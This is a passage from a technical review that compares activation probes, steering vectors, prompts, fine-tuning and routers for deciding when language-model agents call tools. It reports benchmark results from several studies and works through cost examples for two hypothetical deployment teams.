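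Gong and colleagues then split the output of layers 20 to 23 into 655,360 features. When a feature is active, it adds its own direction to the activation. Features more active on analysis requests contributed about twice as much to the call vector as those more active on requests to write code. Most of this contribution came from features that make a call less likely. The model therefore calls by default in this setting, and the word "discuss" suppresses the call.

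When the researchers switched off the five features that suppressed tool calls most, the model called a tool on 25.5% of the analysis requests, up from none. Many other features must also suppress calls, since three quarters of the requests still got no call.

Gong and colleagues found the same pattern in seven models, although control was weaker in some. In IBM's Granite 3.3 8B, the vector reversed only 43% of decisions on the new types of tool. Their pairs also provide little evidence about whether a model needs a tool. "Discuss" and "write" call for different kinds of reply, so a model can tell them apart without judging whether it could do the work without one.

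### One direction or several?

Findings conflict on how simple the decision is inside the model. In their study of call rates, Chen and colleagues argue that a single direction controls the decision across tools, and Gong and colleagues conclude something similar from their pairs of verbs. But Chen and colleagues found no clean direction in the heading study.

Activations at tool headings were widely scattered and often fell into two groups. If one direction represented tool use, they should all have pointed the same way relative to it. The vectors for code, search and questions to the user also differed, with cosine similarities from 0.32 to 0.64 (1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated).

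Similarities of 0.32 to 0.64 are weaker evidence against a shared direction than they may seem. Unrelated vectors with thousands of numbers have a similarity very close to 0, so these figures suggest that the three vectors have a substantial part in common. Some similarity is inevitable, though, because all three start from activations at "Reasoning" headings. The figures are compatible with a shared direction plus a separate part for each tool, which is also how the call-rate study interprets its results on unfamiliar tools.

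The heading study also found that the direction that best reveals the decision is not the best one for changing it. In Llama 3.1 70B, a probe separated "Code" from "Reasoning" headings perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0, but the model still made 1.24 calls per question when steered with the probe's direction. It made 0.24 when steered with the difference of averages, which had an AUROC of 0.95, and 1.68 with a random vector. A probe can use any pattern that accompanies the decision, even one that doesn't affect the model's choice.

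The same caution applies to the need probe by Sun and colleagues. It shows that the model's activations contain information about whether a tool is needed, but not that amplifying this information would improve the model's decisions about when to call one.

The studies probably disagree partly because they compared different things, which could easily produce different directions. Sun and colleagues separated tasks by whether the model fails them, and the call-rate study by how likely the model is to call a tool. Gong and colleagues separated them by what the user asks for, and the heading study by which step comes next in a longer solution. Both Gong and colleagues and the call-rate study used Qwen3-8B, so comparing their two vectors in that model would show how much they overlap.

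### Where these methods stop working

These methods all need access to the model's activations, so they can't be used on closed models unless the provider applies them. Probe-and-Prefill only reads activations and then adds text, while steering requires software that can change activations during every request.

Strong steering also damages the calls. At α = 3, Qwen3-4B began to produce malformed calls in the setting where it was already most likely to use tools. At high strengths, Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS-20B called tools that did not exist, so their 100% rates included some useless calls. Developers have to test each model to find its highest safe strength.

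Models that reason before acting are a more serious obstacle. The decision read at the end of the prompt is informative only if the reply starts there, but a reasoning model may first write thousands of tokens and change its decision as it does so. Chen and colleagues had to bypass this reasoning to read and steer the decision, and Gong and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off. Their results therefore may not carry over to the leading models of 2026, many of which always reason first.

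A new model also needs a new probe or vector, although making one takes far less compute than fine-tuning. Neither defines which actions the model is allowed to take. A vector that increases calls to a search engine may also make the model more likely to send an email, and Gong and colleagues warn that someone could use the same technique to induce calls the user does not want. A developer who raises the call rate with a vector still needs guardrails on tools whose effects can't be undone.

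## How the methods compare on the same tasks

Four of the activation studies also tested conventional methods on the same tasks. Sun and colleagues made the widest comparison, testing prompts, fine-tuning and confidence scores on When2Tool. Their own method, Probe-and-Prefill, reads the model's activations but controls the model through text, by writing the first sentence of its reply. The results therefore show whether activations are a good basis for deciding when to use a tool, but not whether changing activations works better than changing the prompt.

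### Probe-and-Prefill against prompts

At a threshold of 0.5, Probe-and-Prefill made 0.48 fewer tool calls per task than the default prompt, averaged over six models, and lost 1.7 points of accuracy, or 3.6 points per saved call. The instruction "use sparingly" saved almost as many calls (0.46 per task) but lost 8.4 points, or 18.4 per saved call. On hard tasks, Probe-and-Prefill lost 3.4 points per saved call, compared with 31.5 for the instruction.

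Sun and colleagues report saving 38% of calls, the average of the six models' percentages. Early copies of their abstract gave 48%.

The next table shows each model's accuracy and, in brackets, its calls per task. The last column gives the change in accuracy with a prompt to use tools sparingly.

| Model | Default | Probe-and-Prefill, threshold 0.5 | Change with "use sparingly" |
|---|---|---|---|
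| Qwen3-1.7B | 88.2% (1.20) | 88.3% (0.95) | −18.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 89.2% (0.94) | 88.5% (0.58) | −18.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.7% (0.98) | 92.4% (0.55) | −16.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.1% (1.07) | 90.1% (0.51) | −0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5% (1.65) | 69.7% (1.06) | +2.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.1% (1.95) | 88.3% (1.28) | +1.1 |

On Qwen3-32B, Probe-and-Prefill needed about a fifth fewer calls than "use sparingly" at nearly equal accuracy. At a threshold of 0.3, it scored 93.2% with 0.66 calls per task, while "use sparingly" scored 93.3% with 0.85. "Use sparingly" lost less accuracy per saved call (3.6 points, against 7.2 for the probe), but the probe's figure comes from a different threshold, where it saved more than twice as many calls, and further savings tend to reduce accuracy more.

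On Llama-3.1-8B, the "use sparingly" instruction worked better than the probe, giving 81.4% accuracy with 1.27 calls. The prefilled sentence probably lowered accuracy more than the probe's mistakes did, because accuracy was already down to 69.2% at a threshold of 0.1, where most replies begin with the sentence in favour of a tool. When the software wrote the opening characters of the call instead, accuracy at that threshold was 79.9%. Neither version matched the instruction at any threshold. Llama-3.3-70B gained at least 5 points at every threshold.

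On the Qwen3 models, asking the model to reason first came closer to the probe's results than "use sparingly" alone, though reasoning uses extra tokens. With that request and no other instruction about calling, Qwen3-4B scored 83.4% with 0.46 calls per task, while the probe scored 84.8% with the same number of calls. On Qwen3-14B, reasoning first with the "only if necessary" instruction scored 92.4% with 0.73 calls per task, and the probe scored 94.1% with 0.67.

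On the three-step tasks, Probe-and-Prefill's advantage over prompting depends on which prompt it is compared with. Llama-3.3-70B scored 62.4% by default and 80.3% with Probe-and-Prefill, which raised its tool calls from 985 to 1,789. The paper's summary compares this with the best prompt that cut calls by at least 20%, which scored 67.6%. But when an instruction made tools mandatory, the model scored 77.8% with 1,243 calls, so prompting alone achieved most of the gain. The same instruction barely helped Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 42.4% with it and 60.1% with the probe.

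For Qwen3-4B, "use sparingly" scored 83.6% on these 450 tasks with 83 calls. Probe-and-Prefill scored 85.3% with 437 calls, or about 46 extra calls for each additional correct answer.

### Against fine-tuning

Sun and colleagues fine-tuned models on the same kind of labels they used for the probe. Each training example contained the model's direct answer if it had solved the task without tools, and a full run with tool calls if it had not. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B.

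| Method | Accuracy | Calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 89.2% | 0.941 |
| Fine-tuning, 900 examples | 91.3% | 0.951 |
| Fine-tuning, 6,000 examples | 90.0% | 0.998 |
| LoRA, 6,000 examples | 89.6% | 0.937 |
| Probe-and-Prefill, threshold 0.1 | 91.1% | 0.985 |
| Probe-and-Prefill, threshold 0.5 | 88.5% | 0.582 |

Fine-tuning improved the answers but did not reduce tool calls. This is surprising because the model could solve about half of the training tasks without tools, so roughly half of the examples should have shown a direct answer. A model that followed the examples would have made far fewer calls.

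The failure may be specific to this way of training. Sun and colleagues write that their results do not rule out stronger training objectives or other configurations. Xu and colleagues, who also based their labels on each model's own mistakes, reduced tool calls on arithmetic and trivia.

Fine-tuning also did better on the smallest model. With 900 examples, the fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B reached 91.0% accuracy with 0.98 calls per task, compared with 88.3% and 0.95 calls for the probe. A developer who needs higher accuracy and has the resources to train the model might prefer fine-tuning in this case, even though it saved slightly fewer calls.

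### Against confidence scores

Sun and colleagues used three confidence scores to choose the prefilled sentence for Qwen3-4B, to test how the decision is made separately from how it is carried out. The scores were self-ask (the yes/no self-assessment described earlier), first-token probability (the model's probability of opening its reply with a tool call) and the model's stated confidence. Each cell gives accuracy and, in brackets, calls per task.

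| Signal | About 0.76 calls | About 0.6 calls | About 0.5 calls | Fewest calls tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 90.4% (0.76) | 88.5% (0.58) | 84.8% (0.46) | 74.7% (0.29) |
| Self-ask | 87.1% (0.76) | 85.5% (0.62) | 81.4% (0.50) | 77.5% (0.36) |
| First-token probability | 85.6% (0.76) | 82.9% (0.60) | 78.4% (0.45) | 75.2% (0.32) |
| Stated confidence | None | None | 82.4% (0.52) | 78.2% (0.36) |

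The probe scored about 3 points higher than self-ask at the first two budgets. Its lead seems to shrink when calls are scarce. Linear interpolation between the probe's last two results gives about 79% at 0.36 calls, about a point above self-ask and stated confidence.

No threshold on stated confidence produced between 0.52 and 1.03 tool calls per task, apparently because at least half of the tasks tied for the highest confidence score.

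The probe also had the advantage of training on 900 labelled tasks from the same environments, while the confidence scores used no labels. The difficulty probe scored 85.5% with 0.64 calls, no better than self-ask, which scored 85.5% with 0.62. The advantage over self-ask therefore seems to depend on labels from the model's own failures, not just on access to activations.

### Search questions from outside When2Tool

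Sun and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B with a search tool on six sets of factual questions, using the setup of Search-o1, an earlier search agent. They trained a new probe on half of each set and tested it on the other half, which had 63 questions for Bamboogle and 250 for each of the others. The table gives accuracy and the total number of searches.

| Questions | Default | Best prompt listed | Tools mandatory | Probe-and-Prefill, best threshold |
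|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.8% (263) | 44.8% (252) | 44.8% (252) | 42.0% (248) |
| TriviaQA | 69.6% (344) | 68.8% (289) | 68.8% (289) | 69.2% (275) |
| HotpotQA | 26.0% (802) | 27.2% (713) | 26.0% (367) | 28.8% (404) |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 36.4% (670) | 38.4% (561) | 36.0% (312) | 39.2% (297) |
| Bamboogle | 25.4% (188) | 33.3% (145) | 30.2% (78) | 34.9% (87) |
| MuSiQue | 19.6% (829) | 20.4% (362) | 20.4% (362) | 20.4% (431) |

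On Natural Questions, the probe lost 2.8 points of accuracy and saved almost no searches. On MuSiQue, where questions combine three or four facts, it only matched the best prompt's accuracy and used more searches. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the instruction "only if necessary" scored 41.2%, higher than the probe. The paper seems to omit this instruction from its list of best prompts because it led to 706 searches, more than the default.

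Sun and colleagues report up to 56% fewer searches without a loss of accuracy, but most of that saving doesn't require a probe. An instruction making tools mandatory cut searches by 53% to 59% on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA, Bamboogle and MuSiQue. Over all six datasets, the probe used 82 more searches than this instruction and gave 12 more correct answers out of 1,313, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sun and colleagues also picked the probe's threshold for each dataset after seeing the results.

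The probe's advantage was much clearer on When2Tool. One likely reason is that the probes predicted whether a tool was needed less accurately on these questions than on When2Tool. Another is that a search can fail to find the answer, unlike When2Tool's simulated tools.

### Sharing out a limited number of calls

Wu and colleagues compared two ways to allocate a capped number of tool calls. The first kept the model's own calls in order until it reached the cap. The second gave the calls to the questions that their need estimator ranked highest.

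The table shows average scores on the 500 names of people, places and products when search is allowed on at most 40% of them. The random column shows the expected score if the same share of questions were chosen at random for search, calculated from the scores with and without search.

| Model | Random 40% | Model's own choice | Need estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.67 | 0.72 (searched on 30%) | 0.72 |
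| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 (24B) | 0.75 | 0.70 (never searched) | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

The estimator matched or beat every model's own choices. This is a low standard for models that search on nearly every question, such as Llama and Gemma, because keeping their first calls amounts to picking at random. But GPT-OSS-120B reached the estimator's score with fewer searches, and with a 20% cap its own choices scored 0.68, compared with 0.66 for the estimator.

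Mistral scored 5 points higher than when it never searched, but searching at random would have done as well. Its estimator had an AUROC of 0.545, which Wu and colleagues could not distinguish from guessing.

A live system would also face a harder task than this experiment, which ranks all 500 questions at once. Real requests arrive one at a time, so the developer would have to set a threshold and guess how many high-need questions are still to come.

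On GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with large numbers and a calculator as the tool, Mistral did worse with the estimator than when it chose for itself when to call the calculator. Choosing for itself, it called the calculator on 5% of the problems and scored 0.51. With the estimator, it scored 0.48 under a 20% cap on calls and 0.43 under a 40% cap. Mistral uses the calculator badly, and its score falls from 0.52 to 0.28 when it has to call every time.

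Each answer in this test is either right or wrong, so a tool call cannot lower the score on a problem that Mistral would have failed anyway. The score's fall from 0.52 to 0.43 must therefore come from problems that Mistral would have solved alone but that the estimator marked as needing help. Tool calls turned right answers into wrong ones on at least 9% of all the problems.

The other five models did at least as well with the estimator as with their own choices. But a developer could have done about as well or better on GSM-Hard by removing the calculator. Without it, every model except GPT-OSS-120B scored at least as high as with the estimator, and GPT-OSS-120B scored only a point lower (0.66 to 0.67).

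Prompts were a poor way to enforce a budget. When Wu and colleagues told models the price of a call and how many calls remained, most models still exceeded the limit. When models had to work out how many calls remained themselves, none kept its calls under control. A team with a fixed budget therefore needs a cap in the harness, whichever method decides which questions get a call.

### Against a router that reads only the question

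Wu and colleagues also retrained Adaptive-RAG's T5-Large classifier to predict from the text of the question whether a model needs search. They reduced its three classes to two and trained it on the same labelled questions as their estimator. The table shows the results for GPT-OSS-120B on the 500 names.

| Method | Average score | Searches |
|---|---|---|
| Never searches | 0.61 | 0 |
| Model's own choice | 0.72 | 152 |
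| Adaptive-RAG classifier | 0.71 | 348 |
| Need estimator | 0.78 | 351 |
| Always searches | 0.76 | 500 |

The estimator scored 7 points higher than the classifier with almost the same number of searches. However, the paper's main results list a score of 0.76 for the estimator with about 360 searches, so the lead may be closer to 5 points.

Searching on 348 randomly chosen questions would also give about 0.71, so the classifier had learned nothing useful about which questions to search. This is unsurprising, because every question has the same wording apart from the name, and the classifier had only about 400 training examples in each round. Jeong and colleagues trained theirs on 2,400 questions of varied types, with more informative wording. This comparison shows the benefit of activations when the text contains little useful information, and probably overstates the benefit for ordinary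 requests.

### Steering against prompts and fine-tuning

In their study of call rates, Chen and colleagues tested steering with live web search on 200 factual questions about obscure subjects. Under a neutral prompt, Qwen3-4B almost never searched and answered 29% correctly. Increasing the steering strength raised its accuracy to 56%, at about 1.1 searches per question. Accuracy for four other models rose from 18–34% to 44–52%.

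The researchers also wrote a prompt that encouraged the model to check facts by searching, since obscure facts are "easy to get wrong from memory". Steering with this prompt gave 58% accuracy, only 2 points more than steering with the neutral prompt. They also ran the new prompt without steering, but they do not state its accuracy in the text. That figure matters most to a developer, because steering would hardly be worth the trouble if the prompt alone reached 55%.

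An API setting that requires a search would be another natural baseline. The questions come from the least-viewed tenth of the dataset, so most of them need a search, and the best steered setting averaged more than one search per question. Forcing one search on every question might therefore work about as well as steering. Steering would be more likely to show an advantage on a mix of questions where only some need a search.

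In their heading study, Chen and colleagues steered five models on the tasks that Qian and colleagues had used to test SMART, their fine-tuning method, and took the same published results as a baseline. The two methods can therefore be compared, and the next table gives accuracy and calls per question for each.

| Model | Mathematics: fine-tuned | Mathematics: steered | Time: fine-tuned | Time: steered |
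|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 22.8% (0.60) | 11.8% (0.56) | 64% (1.00) | 39% (1.12) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.8% (0.88) | 48.3% (0.35) | 67% (1.05) | 45% (1.50) |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 49.5% (0.82) | 43.5% (0.52) | 70% (1.00) | 47% (1.20) |
| Mistral Small 24B | 69.8% (0.79) | 65.4% (0.13) | 66% (1.00) | 49% (1.48) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.5% (0.94) | 63.2% (0.82) | 66% (1.01) | 49% (1.90) |

Fine-tuning was more accurate than steering in all ten comparisons. On the questions about time, it also used fewer tool calls with every model. Steering saved more calls in mathematics, but for Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B the difference in calls was small and fine-tuning was 9 to 11 points more accurate.

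Steering suppressed useful questions on vague requests, where the agent should ask the user for details. It cut the number of questions Llama 3.1 8B asked per request from 3.77 to 1.32, and lowered the model's score for summarising what the user wanted from 70.2 to 55.2. Fine-tuning barely changed the number of questions.

The comparison is uneven because fine-tuning used thousands of training records and could improve the answers as well as the decision to call a tool, while steering used 60 worked examples and a different prompt. Still, for a team with the resources to train, these results favour fine-tuning over a heading vector.

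### What these papers leave untested

None of the four papers tests its method against a model trained by reinforcement learning with a penalty for tool calls. Such a test could change the conclusions, since this training has cut calls on long tasks without lowering the success rate. If a model already makes few calls, a probe may not be able to remove many more. The probe might also work better, if training brings the model's calls closer to what its activations show.

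The papers also include no guardrails. A combined test could show whether steering a model towards more calls leads to more blocked ones.

All the activation methods ran on open models. Wu and colleagues included GPT-5.5, but they could measure only its own decisions because OpenAI does not provide access to its activations. The results are therefore not direct evidence about the leading closed models, which differ from the open models tested in size and in their reasoning before acting.

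The comparisons also lack long tasks. The longest chains in When2Tool have three steps, whereas a coding or research agent may make dozens of calls. New results at each step change the information available to the model, so a probe trained on opening prompts may be inaccurate at later steps. No paper compares a probe with a steering vector on the same tasks, so it is unclear which makes better use of activations.

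### All the methods side by side

The table below covers the methods from this and earlier sections. "Both" in the fourth column means a method can increase or reduce tool calls.

| Method | Access required | Set-up cost | Cost per request | Direction | How to adjust it | Enforces permission? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt instruction | Any API | Minutes, plus testing | A few tokens | Both, unreliably | Rewrite and test again | No |
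| Optimised prompts and tool descriptions | Any API | Scored tasks and many model runs | Often longer prompts | Mostly which tool | Run the optimiser again | No |
| API settings and tool list | Any API that offers them | Very low | None | Both | Force, allow or forbid, per request | Yes, unless another tool can do the same thing |
| Fixed rules | The harness | Turning policy into rules | Very low | Blocks calls, or requires one before another | Edit the rules | Yes, where a rule applies |
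| Checking model | The harness | Testing on real calls | An extra model run for each checked call | Mainly blocks | Change its instructions | Mostly, with some misses |
| Cap on calls or spending | The harness | Very low | None | Reduces | Change the number | Only the total |
| Fine-tuning | Weights, or a provider's training service | Labelled examples and GPU time | None | Both | Train again | No |
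| Reinforcement learning | Weights | Tasks with checkable answers and more GPU time | None | Both, though a penalty mainly reduces calls | Train again, unless training included effort levels | No |
| Uncertainty score | Any API for stated confidence, token probabilities for some others | Calibration questions | From a few tokens to ten extra runs | Both | Move the threshold | No |
| Router or tool retriever | The harness | Labels for a classifier, or stored tool embeddings | A small model run or a search | Both | Threshold, list length or retraining | Only for tools it withholds |
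| Probe with prefilled text | Activations and the start of the reply | 90 to 900 labelled tasks and seconds of training | Under a millisecond | Both | Move the threshold | No |
| Steering vector | Software that can change activations | A few thousand unlabelled prompts, or some worked examples | Very low | Both | Change the strength, up to the point where calls break | No |

### A team with API access only

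Suppose the shop from earlier sections runs its assistant on a closed model. A correct answer is worth 50 cents and a search costs 10 cents, so a search is worth paying for only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 20 percentage points.

The team can't train a probe, but it can measure the utility of search directly. It runs 400 past questions twice, once with search forbidden and once with search required, and groups the results by type of question. The numbers in this example are invented.

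| Kind of question | Number | Correct without search | Correct with search | Average gain from a search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices and stock | 150 | 45 (30%) | 135 (90%) | +20 cents |
| Shop policies, already in the system prompt | 150 | 144 (96%) | 138 (92%) | −12 cents |
| Comparisons between products | 100 | 70 (70%) | 80 (80%) | −5 cents |

If the assistant always searches, it answers 353 questions correctly and is worth $136.50 after search costs. If it never searches, it is worth $129.50. If it searches only for prices and stock, it answers 349 correctly with 150 searches and is worth $159.50.

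The cheapest way to apply this rule is an instruction that names the kinds of question that need a search. If the model still searches for shop policies in tests, a small router can classify each request and have the harness require or forbid the first search. When it is unclear whether a question is about price or policy, the router should favor searching, because skipping a search on a price question loses 20 cents, while an extra search on a policy question loses 12. Searching is better whenever the chance of a price question is above 12/32, or 37.5%.

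For product comparisons, the team could also ask the model how confident it is. Searching isn't worthwhile on average, but it might be for the comparisons with the lowest confidence, and the team can check this on the 100 test questions.

Refunds need a separate control. A rule in the harness sends any refund above $100 to an employee, regardless of the prompt or the router's output.

### A team hosting an open model

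A second team runs Qwen3-4B on its own servers for tasks like those in When2Tool. It can use any of the methods, so it compares their operating points at its price per call. The last two columns show accuracy times the value of a correct answer (again 50 cents), minus the cost of calls, based on Sun and colleagues' measurements.

| Method | Accuracy (calls per task) | Value per task if a call costs 10 cents | Value per task if a call costs 1 cent |
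|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 89.2% (0.94) | 35.2 cents | 43.7 cents |
| "Use sparingly" | 70.7% (0.22) | 33.2 cents | 35.1 cents |
| Reasoning first, before the cost of its tokens | 83.4% (0.46) | 37.1 cents | 41.2 cents |
| Fine-tuning, 900 examples | 91.3% (0.95) | 36.1 cents | 44.7 cents |
| Probe, threshold 0.1 | 91.1% (0.98) | 35.7 cents | 44.6 cents |
| Probe, threshold 0.3 | 90.4% (0.76) | 37.6 cents | 44.4 cents |
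| Probe, threshold 0.5 | 88.5% (0.58) | 38.4 cents | 43.7 cents |
| Probe, threshold 0.7 | 84.8% (0.46) | 37.8 cents | 41.9 cents |

When a call costs 10 cents, the best choice for the team is the probe with a threshold of about 0.5, which is worth 3.2 cents more per task than the default. At 1 cent, fine-tuning is best by a tenth of a cent. The probe at a threshold of 0.1 is almost as good, takes seconds to train and lets the team raise the threshold if the price goes up.

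Before deciding, the team should run the same comparison on its own tasks, which requires a sample that the model has attempted without tools. The baselines should include "use sparingly" and mandatory tool use, because each sometimes matched or beat the probe. The team should also test each of the two prefilled sentences without the probe, by starting every reply with it. If accuracy falls sharply, as it probably would with Llama-3.1-8B, the team can instead pass the probe's decision to the harness, which then lists or withholds the tool for that request.

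If the model always reasons at length before acting, a probe at the end of the prompt may read the decision too early, and training is probably the better choice. If the model rarely calls tools and the team has no labels, steering is worth trying, provided it beats a prompt that encourages calls. Before making the model call tools more often, the team should set up rules in the harness for tools that send messages or spend money.
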